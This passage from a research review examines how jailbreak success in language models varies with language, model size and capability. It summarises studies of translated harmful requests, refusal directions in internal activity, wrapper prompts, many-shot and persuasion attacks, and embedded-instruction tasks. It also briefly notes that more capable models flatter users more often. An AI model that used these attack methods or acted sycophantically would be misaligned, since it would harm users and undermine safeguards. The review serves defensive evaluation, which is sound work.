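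The reversal is clearest for Grok, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali for versions of Grok that did not reason before answering, and 10.0% and 6.8% for versions that did. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek and Claude, whose overall rates were below 5%. At a rate of 3%, about nine of the 315 prompts succeed in each language, so a few prompts can change which language comes last.

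Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, a separate benchmark whose creators used machine translation. English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern and eight GPT configurations did. Some models therefore fail most in English, but which ones do depends partly on the prompts.

### Can poor comprehension explain the reversal?

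Grok might look safer in Bengali only because it understands Bengali less well. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify Grok's replies as genuine responses or signs of incomprehension. Across Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined, 2.2% of replies showed incomprehension. Correcting for incomprehension changed the rate of harmful answers by less than one percentage point in every language.

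The two-step model shows how much of the gap this leaves unexplained. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts that Grok would have had to misunderstand if its compliance rate on the prompts it understood were the same in both languages.

| Language | Harmful answers | Incomprehension found | Incomprehension needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | – |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 30% |
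| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 33% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 44% |

The audit probably missed some cases of incomprehension, because its instructions were to count every refusal as genuine. MultiJail has no harmless prompts for comparison, so its results can't show whether Grok recognises harm better in Bengali or just refuses more prompts of every kind. But the reversal would disappear only if the audit had missed most cases of incomprehension.

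An evaluator who measures comprehension separately can build it into the formula:

P(harmful answer) = u · (1 − σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])).

Here u is the model's comprehension in that language, and the other terms apply only to prompts it has understood. A positive δ would then mean that the model is more likely to refuse prompts it understands in that language, though not necessarily because it recognises harm.

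### Bad translations and unfamiliar ideas

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The automated measures of quality are noisy, which would weaken any measured relationship, but ratings by native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali were even less closely related to τ.

A weak average relationship can hide a few serious errors. The native speakers found significant problems in 106 of the 945 translations they rated, about 11%. Six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme gaps, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, a Bengali translator turned a question about illegal drugs into one about medicine. Models answered it more often than the English original, but we can infer little from that about their safety training in Bengali.

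Some gaps remained even when the translation was perfect. Native speakers examined 30 such prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American institutions, for example, and others sounded less threatening in the target language. The sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are. Large gaps were more frequent for theft and weapons than for discrimination, but harm category and language together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, most of which is specific to individual prompts.

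### Predicting results the model had not seen

To test the formula's predictions, Zhang and colleagues hid part of the data in three ways: one model family at a time, one language at a time, and a random fifth of the results. They scored predictions by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen harmful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

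| Prediction method | New model family | New language | Random fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's average | 0.500 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Average for the same prompt in the same language | 0.863 | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| IRT without τ | 0.807 | 0.875 | 0.887 |
| Full IRT model | 0.834 | 0.875 | 0.939 |

The full IRT model did worse than a simple lookup on new model families. The lookup uses only how often the other four families responded safely to the same prompt in the same language. The IRT model also needs the new models' values of θ and δ, and hiding a whole family removes the data for estimating them. To rank prompts by how likely a new developer's model is to fail on them, an evaluator should start with the lookup and switch to the IRT model after testing the new model on some prompts.

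The score of 0.875 on new languages, which looks like the best result in the table, was compared with a weak baseline. The lookup had no data for the hidden language, so its predictions were only guesses. Zhang and colleagues did not try an obvious alternative, which is to average each prompt's results over the other nine languages, perhaps with an adjustment for each model. The prompt-specific gaps didn't help, since τ can't be estimated for a language without data. The predictions for the new language relied instead on each model's general safety and each prompt's difficulty.

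The random split favours the full model because, when it predicts a base model's response to a prompt at one setting, the training data usually include that base model's responses to the same prompt at other settings. Holding out all of a base model's settings together would be a harder and more realistic test.

### Failing to recognise harm or failing to refuse

The IRT model shows where a language model fails, but not why it refuses a request in English and answers the same request in Swahili. The language model may not detect the harm in Swahili, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. More safety training might fix the second problem, while the first might also require better knowledge of Swahili.

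In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) looked for signs of harm in the internal activity of three open models. They first measured refusals in 23 languages, including ten high-resource and six low-resource languages. The table shows average refusal rates in per cent.

| Target model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, high-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
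|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |

On average, all three models refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones in low-resource languages, and both changes narrowed the harm gap. In one extreme case, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate in a low-resource language, but also 39.8% of harmless ones.

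Aziz and colleagues averaged each model's internal activity over harmful requests in the high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference. They gave each new request a harm score based on its position along the direction defined by this difference. In most of the 23 languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused.

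The models also seem to use this information. When the researchers removed the direction, refusal of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. In low-resource languages, harmful requests had lower scores than usual. Adding the direction raised refusal in those languages, but the researchers had to add more of it. This is consistent with the idea that the models represent the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal.

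Strengthening the signal prevented only some of the failures. The researchers trained a detector on the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, and strengthened the signal whenever the detector flagged a request. Average refusal of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The detector had missed almost all of the harmful requests that Gemma still did not refuse. It had flagged about two thirds of those that Qwen did not refuse, and about half of those that Llama did not refuse.

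One weakness of the study is that its harmless requests were general instructions that did not closely match the harmful ones, so a score that separates the two sets could partly reflect topic. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) avoided this by pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one that had nearly the same wording. It tested Llama, Qwen and Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of training text.

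In the first three language tiers, detectors trained separately for each language distinguished harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.85. Yet under plain translation, Llama's average non-refusal rate rose from about 8% in the first tier to more than 70% in the third and fourth. For third-tier languages, this is consistent with Aziz and colleagues' view that models detect harmful requests without refusing them. In the fourth tier, the harm signal itself broke down, and the detectors for Yoruba and Zulu performed close to chance in the models' later layers.

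Aziz and colleagues also included Yoruba, and concluded that a complete absence of harm information could not explain many of the failures in low-resource languages. Matched pairs might explain the difference, since a model could recognise the topic of a Yoruba request without recognising what the user wants to do. The studies also measured internal activity in different ways, so the question is still open for the lowest-resource languages.

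Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack. The 100% success rate against Llama in Yoruba may therefore include many replies where the model had not understood the request. Some of their other results also look odd. For example, success against Qwen fell from 90% to 0% when they rewrote Scottish Gaelic in Latin letters, which should hardly change the text because Gaelic already uses them. An error in the data or the scoring seems more likely than a real change in safety.

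Recognising harm may also require much less comprehension than giving a useful answer. The three models tested by Aziz and colleagues scored between 23% and 35% on a translated multiple-choice test in four low-resource languages, where guessing would score about 25%. Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili, yet it refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests and 1.0% of harmless ones. When models with such low scores don't refuse, their answers may be of little use to an attacker, so non-refusal rates probably overstate the danger in these languages.

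### What the benchmarks can separate

Multilingual benchmarks differ in ways that determine which explanations an evaluator can test.

| Benchmark | Languages | Where the non-English requests come from | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | Human translation from English | None |
| PolyRefuse, as extended by Aziz and colleagues | 23 | Machine translation from English | Yes, but not closely matched |
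| Minionese | 18 | Machine translation from English | Yes, closely matched |
| IndoSafety | 5 Indonesian varieties | Native speakers wrote or edited them | None |

MultiJail is the safest choice of the first three for translation quality, despite its errors, but it can't show whether a model refuses a request because it is harmful. Minionese can show this, although machine translation may lose the harmful phrase that distinguishes the two items in a pair.

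Translated requests also leave out local harms. Without any intervention, Gemma refused only 14.9% of harmful requests in IndoSafety, which includes risks specific to Indonesia, but at least 54.9% in every language of PolyRefuse. This gap overstates the problem, because IndoSafety also covers less obvious harms, such as misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, where refusing may not be the best response. Zhang and colleagues know of no benchmark whose requests are unambiguous, comparable across languages and written by native speakers. Estimating δ and τ requires comparable requests, so locally written requests work better as an addition to translated ones than as a replacement.

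### Does failure rise or fall with comprehension?

For plain translated requests, the relationship between a model's knowledge of a language and its rate of harmful answers differs by model. In the small open models, harmful answers or non-refusals generally become less common as knowledge of the language improves. Across all six of their models and ten languages, Atil and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy in a language and the rate of harmful answers, partly because stronger models are safer in every language. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely give harmful answers in any language, and their rates hardly vary. On MultiJail, the Grok models give harmful answers most often in English, so their rate rises with knowledge of the language.

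Adding an attack changes the results. Atil and colleagues combined translation with two attacks, one that restates the request in formal logic and one that uses an optimised adversarial prompt. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that received a harmful answer, with the models in rough order of capability.

| Target model | Plain: English / Telugu | Formal logic: English / Telugu | Adversarial prompt: English / Telugu |
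|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 / 47.5 | 80.0 / 19.0 | 99.0 / 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 / 50.0 | 74.0 / 40.0 | 94.5 / 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 / 35.5 | 59.5 / 27.5 | 99.5 / 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 / 49.5 | 66.5 / 27.0 | 47.5 / 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0 / 4.0 | 61.0 / 54.5 | 15.0 / 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 / 2.5 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 16.0 |

All four open models were safer in English than in Telugu on plain requests, but less safe in English under the logic attack. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at interpreting unusual prompts in languages they know well, but lack the safety training to refuse them. In the two-step model, the attack makes the request harder to decode, and a model's poor Telugu then lowers the attack's success rate more than its weak Telugu safety training raises it.

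Under the adversarial prompt, the three weaker models were again less safe in English, but the three stronger ones were less safe in Telugu. The stronger models may be capable enough in Telugu to follow the attack but refuse less reliably than in English. From weaker to stronger models, the share of harmful answers in Telugu rises from 58.0% to 81.5% and then falls to 16.0%, while in English it mostly falls. The two-step model predicts this difference if Telugu makes the attack harder to decode and moves the peak in harmful answers towards more capable models.

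AdvBench requests produced a similar peak in Telugu, but in Bengali the rate stayed high and roughly level until it dropped for Sonnet 4. The models also came from four developers and differed in safety training. Atil and colleagues did not count invalid replies as harmful or measure comprehension under the attacks, so low rates in Telugu may reflect both confusion and refusal.

Marx and Dunaiski found a similar pattern for attacks spread over several messages. With machine-translated messages, rates of harmful answers ranged from 52.7% to 83.6% in English but from 21.8% to 58.2% in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where models also gave more irrelevant or garbled replies. The rates correlated strongly with translation quality (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the measure). But with so few languages, any other difference between them, such as the amount of training text, could produce the same correlation.

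Native speakers then corrected the opening message and carried on the conversations. Success rose by about 12 percentage points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski take this as confirmation that poor translation had weakened the attacks. But success also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. People who adapt to a model's replies may be better attackers than a fixed script, and that could account for the whole gain. To isolate the effect of translation, an evaluator would need native speakers to correct every message of the fixed script without changing the conversation.

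## Predicting attack success from general capability

Atil and colleagues listed their models in rough order of capability and found that some attacks became less successful against more capable models, while others became more successful before declining. A rough order is not enough to measure how much of this change is associated with capability. An evaluator also needs a capability score for each target model, independent of the jailbreak tests, and a way to separate capability from the effort each developer put into safety.

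### Choosing the score

The capability score is the value of c in both steps of the two-step model. It should be unrelated to refusal, available for every target, and able to distinguish the strongest models. The evaluator should also measure it under the settings used for the attacks, because a published score may not hold for a compressed copy of the model or a version with its reasoning switched off.

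Parameter count is easy to look up but is a poor measure of general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) derives a better one from the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks. It rescales each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This combination captures 70.8% of the variation in scores. On the resulting scale, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, while Falcon 40B scored only 0.54 with five times as many parameters. Llama-2 7B, almost the same size as Llama-3 8B, scored −1.86.

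A single benchmark is simpler, but it measures capability less precisely. The benchmarks in that study had an average correlation of only 67.5% with each other. Noise in the score matters because it flattens the estimated relationship:

estimated slope ≈ true slope × (true variance)/(true variance + noise variance).

If noise makes up a quarter of the variance in the scores, a true slope of −1 will look like −0.75. An evaluator who uses a combined score should keep the original weights and rescaling, since recalculating them for each new model would change the old models' scores.

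### Capability and safety effort

Suppose developer A has three models with capabilities of −1, 0 and 1, and an attack succeeds against each half the time (log-odds of 0). Developer B has models at 1, 2 and 3 and spends more on safety, so the attack has log-odds of −2 against all three. Capability makes no difference among either developer's models. Yet a straight line fitted to all six points has a slope of −0.6, and an evaluator would conclude that robustness rises with capability.

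For requests that every target understands, the two-step model gives

log-odds of success = b(s − h − g · c − f).

Giving each family its own offset f removes the problem in the example, because only comparisons within a family then affect the estimate of g. However, a family with only one model contributes nothing to that estimate.

A common compromise treats the offsets as random draws from one distribution, which makes fuller use of the data. The standard version assumes that the offsets are unrelated to capability, but this is the assumption in doubt. The evaluator can relax it by splitting c into the family's average and each model's difference from that average, and fitting a separate slope to each. If the two slopes differ, the pattern between developers reflects something besides capability.

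None of this helps if a developer trains its largest model more carefully than its smallest. Sending more requests doesn't help either, since capability varies only between models.

### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov and colleagues ran the largest study of both attacker and target capability. Its first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The revised version of February 2026, described earlier, covers more than 600 and uses the word "trends" instead of "laws". The attackers are language models that imitate human testers and rely mostly on persuasion. An attack counts as successful if any of up to 25 attempts works.

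The study measures capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro and defines

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where the logit of a score is its log-odds. A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. The median curve across targets is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If the attacker and target both score 0.62, the gap is 0 and the predicted success rate is about 31%. Against a target that scores 0.80, the same attacker has a gap of 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90. The log-odds of success fall to about −2.34, which is a success rate of about 9%.

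Each curve covers one fixed target and many attackers, so its slope measures the effect of changing the attacker. Applying that slope to a stronger target assumes that a unit of target capability cancels a unit of attacker capability. In the two-step model, where the attacker's capability contributes to attack strength, this assumption gives a b · g of 1.73 per unit of the target's MMLU-Pro logit, which would make g clearly positive. If the intercept also rose by 1 for each unit of target capability, success against the target scoring 0.80 would be 19%, not 9%.

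As described earlier, attacks succeed less often against higher-scoring targets, which is separate evidence that robustness rises with capability. But that comparison includes models from different developers, so it could have the same problem as the example above. The four early Llama outliers show how large a family offset can be.

The absolute predictions are less reliable than the slope. In the fits for individual targets, 19 of the 23 targets outside the outlying Llama group have positive intercepts, meaning that an equally capable attacker succeeds more than half the time. This is hard to reconcile with a typical intercept of −0.79. If the intercept were +0.79 instead, the two predictions would be 69% and 32%, but the drop between them would still be 1.55 on the log-odds scale.

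General capability is also an incomplete measure of an attacker. Attack success was associated with high attacker scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, which makes sense if the attacks depend on persuasion.

### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues infer that attackers of fixed capability, such as people, may become ineffective against future models. Suppose a skilled human tester is equivalent to an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.90. The median curve then predicts a success rate of 31% against a target that also scores 0.90, 11% against one that scores 0.95 and 2% against one that scores 0.98. Scores of 0.95 and 0.98 differ by only three questions in a hundred, so a similar error rate in the benchmark's answer key could change the forecast as much as real progress would.

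The forecast assumes that a score on a multiple-choice exam captures what makes a person good at attacking models, that a curve fitted to language-model attackers also holds for people, and that developers keep improving safety training as their models become more capable. It also assumes that human attackers don't get better, which is the weakest assumption because a person can have a strong model write the attacks.

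If the target stays at 0.62 and the attacker improves from 0.62 to 0.80, the predicted success rate rises from 31% to 68%. This prediction has firmer support than the forecast about people because it changes only the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues warn that better open models increase the risk to existing systems.

Testing the forecast for human attackers would require giving the same testers the same requests and number of attempts against successive models from several developers. Zhu and colleagues instead measured how much of its ability a model keeps under attack. On four of their five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 with thinking was nearly as accurate under attack as Opus 4.5 was without one. So even if successful attacks on strong models become rare, each one may give the attacker a more capable model.

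### Size within Llama and Qwen

Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between developers. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, November 2026) tested twelve models with 400 harmful requests each. Every model received the requests in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts, or wrappers. A judge decided whether each reply fulfilled the request, and one person rechecked about a tenth of the replies.

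In the table, the shift is the log-odds of success with the wrapper minus the log-odds without it. The last column shows the shift after reducing the wrapped success rate by the share of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer.

| Target model | Parameters | Plain success | Wrapped success | Shift | Shift without unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.90 | 1.59 |
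| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.39 | 1.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.06 | 1.93 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 | 1.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 | 1.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 2.23 | 1.34 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 4.8% | 25.4% | 1.91 | 1.34 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 6.0% | 41.0% | 2.39 | 2.14 |
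| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 1.8% | 12.0% | 2.01 | 1.93 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | not public | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 1.73 | 1.66 |

The success rate of wrapped requests falls steeply with model size in both families. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the log-odds of success drop by 2.8, about as much as a wrapper adds. The twelve models rank in almost the same order on plain requests as on wrapped ones (a rank correlation of 0.96), so a test without attacks would have ranked them well but badly understated how often they fail under attack.

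Models within a family differ in more than size. Pal ran the models below 8 billion parameters locally in compressed form and used hosted services for the larger ones, with different default settings for randomness. In the Qwen family, the log-odds fall by about 0.7 for each tenfold increase in size between 0.5B and 7B, but by about 2.0 between 7B and 72B, where Pal switched to a hosted service. In the Llama family, the two falls are similar, at about 1.0 and 1.2, but the largest model belongs to a different generation from the other two. Running the same model both ways would show how much the switch matters.

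Earlier findings are mixed. According to Pal, the original HarmBench study tested families from 7B to 70B and found no link between size and robustness within them. Pal suggests that the newer result may differ because it includes much smaller models, uses fixed wrappers instead of optimised attacks, and combines different settings and Llama generations. The smaller models can't fully explain the difference, since most of the fall in the Qwen family occurs between 7B and 72B. Pal also cites work by Sibo Yi and colleagues, who found that most small models were weaker than large ones and that safety was more closely related to size under jailbreaks than under direct requests.

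Two models don't fit the pattern. Phi-3.5-mini is only slightly larger than Llama-3.2-3B, but attacks succeeded less than half as often against it. The difference is 1.2 on the log-odds scale, so predicting Phi's vulnerability from its size would be off by about half the effect of a wrapper. Phi's lead over the other small models is uncertain, though, because it was the only local model that always chose the most likely next word. Pal also compared the internal activity of Phi and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Under the wrappers, the separation between refusing and complying stayed clear in Phi and mostly disappeared in Qwen, but the two models differ too much in size for this to explain Phi's result.

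Mixtral is less robust than its 47 billion parameters would suggest. However, it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 13 billion of them for each word, and its robustness is not unusual for a model of that size. The design itself is probably not the cause, since DeepSeek-V3 shares it and was among the most robust models. Mixtral is also the oldest model in the study, so its safety training may be out of date.

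### Is the shift constant enough for an additive model?

If each wrapper adds the same amount to every target's log-odds, an evaluator can calculate the log-odds by adding one number for the attack and one for the target. In the two-step model, this happens when every target understands the request and the discrimination b is the same for all of them. The shift is then b · s, whatever the target's capability.

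The shifts run from 1.7 to 2.9, so a wrapper multiplies the odds of success by between 5.7 and 18.1. The standard errors are between 0.17 and 0.41, so sampling error could explain much of this range. A standard test of whether all twelve shifts are equal gives p ≈ 0.07, or p ≈ 0.7 without Qwen2.5-0.5B. The increase in percentage points varies much more, from 7.6 to 59.0, mostly because the models start from different baselines.

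An average shift of 2.3 predicts success rates more accurately for some targets than for others. It predicts a wrapped success rate of 66% for Llama-3.2-1B, almost exactly the measured rate. But it predicts 57% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the measured rate was 71%, and 26% for Llama-3.1-70B, where the measured rate was 17%. The additive model is accurate enough for a first estimate but not for deciding whether a model meets a strict limit.

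Three defensible ways of scoring the replies lead to different conclusions about whether wrappers affect small models more than large ones, and so about how capability and attack strength interact. The measured shift averages 2.33 for the six small models and 2.00 for the six large ones. When Pal assumed that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of other replies, the averages became nearly equal, at 2.59 and 2.56. Leaving out the unclear replies instead reverses the order, with averages of about 1.5 and 1.9. This last calculation is deliberately harsh, because some unclear replies contained harmful material, and it corrects only the wrapped results.

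The baseline is the least reliable part. A 1.8% success rate on plain requests is seven out of 400. If the judge wrongly flags slightly more than 1.8% of safe replies, all seven could be mistakes, and the shift for the most robust models would be meaningless. An evaluator testing an additive model should therefore have people check every flagged reply to a plain request, which takes little time when there are so few.

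The result also covers only wrappers in ordinary language. A constant shift could not describe the effect of the two-layer ciphers discussed earlier, because they reversed the ranking of the models.

### Early exits from one network

A tighter comparison would change capability without changing safety training. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) came close in October by taking answers from different depths of the same network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and an early exit produces the next word before the text has passed through them all. Earlier exits are faster but less capable.

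The researchers left the 32-layer networks of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B unchanged and added small trained exit modules after layers 15, 18 and 21. They attacked each exit separately with text found by numerical optimisation, using 50 requests from each of two sets. HellaSwag, in the table, tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of an everyday passage.

| Network and exit | MMLU | HellaSwag | HarmBench success | AdvBench success |
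|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, layer 15 | 31.0% | 51.9% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3-8B, layer 18 | 61.4% | 58.1% | 12% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B, layer 21 | 62.6% | 63.5% | 12% | 12% |
| LLaMA3-8B, full network | 62.1% | 79.2% | 28% | 28% |
| LLaMA2-7B, layer 15 | 36.9% | 63.0% | 36% | 46% |
| LLaMA2-7B, full network | 40.9% | 76.0% | 44% | 54% |

For LLaMA3, attack success rises with exit depth, from 2 to 14 successes in 50, a difference too large to be chance. For LLaMA2, it rises by 8 percentage points on both sets of requests, which is less than one standard error in each case. Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe shallow exits as consistently more robust, but the LLaMA2 data are also compatible with no effect.

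The choice of capability score strongly affects how well capability predicts attack success. LLaMA3's MMLU score doubles between layers 15 and 18 and then barely changes, while attack success on HarmBench more than doubles between layer 21 and the full network. Most of the increase in vulnerability therefore happens while the MMLU score is nearly constant, whereas the HellaSwag score rises along with vulnerability.

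Unlike in the size comparison, the attack in this experiment succeeded more often when the model was more capable. It is less clear which part of the two-step model explains this. The shallowest LLaMA3 exit scored only a little above chance (25%) on MMLU, so it may have been unable to produce a harmful answer. The attack was also harder to optimise at shallow exits, and since every exit got the same 150 search steps, a longer search might have narrowed the difference.

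Training was not quite constant either, because each exit module learned to imitate the full network on general text and may have copied refusals better or worse than ordinary answers. An evaluator could check for this difference by sending plain harmful requests and matched harmless ones through every exit before adding an attack.

### When capability helps the attacker

Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack from 2024, shows why this can happen without any encoding. It puts many examples in a long prompt to change how the target responds. A target that can follow long texts and learn from examples within them is easier to influence this way, so the attack exploits a skill that developers want to improve.

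In the two-step model, an attack like this has a strength that depends on the target. If s = s₀ + μ · c, the log-odds of compliance are

b(s₀ − h − f + (μ − g) · c).

Success rises with capability if learning from the examples improves faster than robustness does (μ > g), and falls if robustness improves faster. Either can happen even if comprehension is perfect at every capability level. The same formula applies to Wei and colleagues' competing objectives when a stronger model follows an attacker's instructions more faithfully.

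Ren and colleagues give a reason not to assume that g is large. They calculated rank correlations between their capability score and many safety benchmarks, each scored so that higher meant safer. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations. It was −66.8% for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, so more capable models tended to give in to users more often. As models improve, they can therefore get better at recognising what is right while getting worse at acting on it. These benchmarks don't involve jailbreaks, and the correlations pool models from different developers, so they can't give a value for g. A rank correlation can also be close to zero when safety rises and then falls with capability.

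For attacks that use numerical optimisation, results are mixed. Success rose with size in the DeepSeek models mentioned earlier and with depth in LLaMA3, but it fell with size in the preliminary Qwen2.5 work by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a broader study by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, covers several model families and attacks, but on classification tasks, where an attack tries to make the model choose the wrong label. These tasks involve no harmful request to refuse, so the results concern robustness in a wider sense than θ.

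### The direction for each class of attack

| Class of attack | Success as capability rises | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain request | Falls | Pal, within Llama and Qwen | Large and small models ran under different conditions |
| Fixed wrapper in ordinary language | Falls | Pal, same comparison | The HarmBench study found no effect of size within families |
| Persuasion by a language model | Falls for a fixed attacker | Panfilov and colleagues | Developers of stronger targets may take more care |
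| Numerical optimisation | Unsettled | Najmuldeen and Mousavi (rises); preliminary Qwen2.5 work (falls) | The search may be easier on some targets |
| Many examples in a long prompt | Rises if μ > g | The way the attack works | Safety training may cover it |
| Encoding | Rises while comprehension is the limit, then depends on refusal | Decoding tests described earlier | Few comparisons hold safety training fixed |

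A joint model needs a separate capability slope for each class of attack. A single slope would depend on the mix of attacks in the test, so adding more encoding attacks could change its sign even if the models stayed the same. Most studies have too few families to estimate six slopes well, so the slopes should be partly constrained. An evaluator can pull them towards a common average, letting them differ where the data support it.

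The fitted model should then predict the results of an entire family that was not in the fitting data. For a developer with no earlier results, the prediction has to include the uncertainty in f. If offsets typically differ by 1 on the log-odds scale, a central prediction of 20% has a range of roughly 8% to 40%, not counting error in the slope. Testing one of the developer's models narrows that range considerably, provided the next model has had similar safety training.

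## Testing whether vulnerability rises and then falls

The two-step model predicts that attack success peaks if robustness grows with capability, but the peak may lie outside the range of models tested. To show that a peak is real, an evaluator needs evidence that success falls among the stronger models:

- There should be several models on each side of the supposed peak.
- Every model should face the same attack, with the same settings and number of attempts.
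- The evaluator should measure comprehension for every model.
- The fall should be larger than a ceiling or errors by the judge could produce.

Measuring comprehension makes it possible to test why vulnerability rises and then falls, as well as whether it does. If the two-step model is right, comprehension should rise with capability while compliance with understood requests falls. Comprehension should also be incomplete at the peak, because once a model understands every request, further capability can only make it more robust. A peak among models that already understand every request needs another explanation, such as weaker safety training in the middle of the capability range.

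When attack success levels off near 100%, it can appear to fall, because random variation has more room to lower the rate than to raise it. Judge errors also tend to make the highest rates on a curve the least reliable. Pal found that judge agreement fell as attack success rose.

### Trends that reversed in larger models

Earlier work on inverse scaling shows that a trend can easily change direction. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The contest received 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, and none met the standard for a higher prize. The organisers also tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case entrants had picked examples that exploited quirks of the public models.

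Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran the winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. (This is not the Wei who led *Jailbroken*.) The largest PaLM had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, but it fell and then recovered on six, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling, and rose on the remaining one. The table groups the tasks by the cause that McKenzie and colleagues suspected.

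| Suspected cause | Winning tasks | Still falling in PaLM | U-shaped in PaLM | Rising in PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Imitation of human mistakes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An easier distractor task | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

A distractor task is an easier task that a model can perform in place of the intended one. In one winning entry, the question is what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". Small models perform at chance, while larger ones can identify a beagle as a dog but answer as if the "not" were absent, so they score worse than chance. A still more capable model should account for the negation and answer correctly, which would make accuracy U-shaped as capability increases.

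An encoded harmful request has a similar structure if we treat answering it as the distractor and refusing it as the real task. Weak models can do neither, stronger ones decode and answer, and the strongest decode and refuse. As capability increases, safety would then follow a U-shaped curve and attack success an inverted U. One difference is that a model that understands nothing scores about 50% on a two-option question but looks almost perfectly safe on a jailbreak test.

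The PaLM results only partly support the distractor account. Two of the four tasks that McKenzie and colleagues classed as distractor tasks kept getting worse as PaLM grew, while four tasks from other groups recovered. Wei, Kim and colleagues propose a distractor for every task, but they call the explanation speculative and did not test it. They had only four sizes of PaLM, and the largest often did no better than the smallest.

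GPT-4 later did well on one task on which PaLM had kept getting worse, but it scored below chance on another where the largest PaLM had improved slightly. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, the scaling curves for all four tasks that were still getting worse became U-shaped or flat. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) has since reported inverse scaling with longer reasoning also.

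One of the winning tasks tested a kind of attack by asking models to copy or capitalise text and ignore any instructions inside it. McKenzie and colleagues found that errors were high in small models, fell until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations, and then rose again. The small models could not copy the text, while the large ones began to obey the embedded instructions. Vulnerability was therefore still growing in the largest models tested, so evaluators can't assume that every attack eventually becomes less effective as models grow.

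### Why a quadratic curve is not enough

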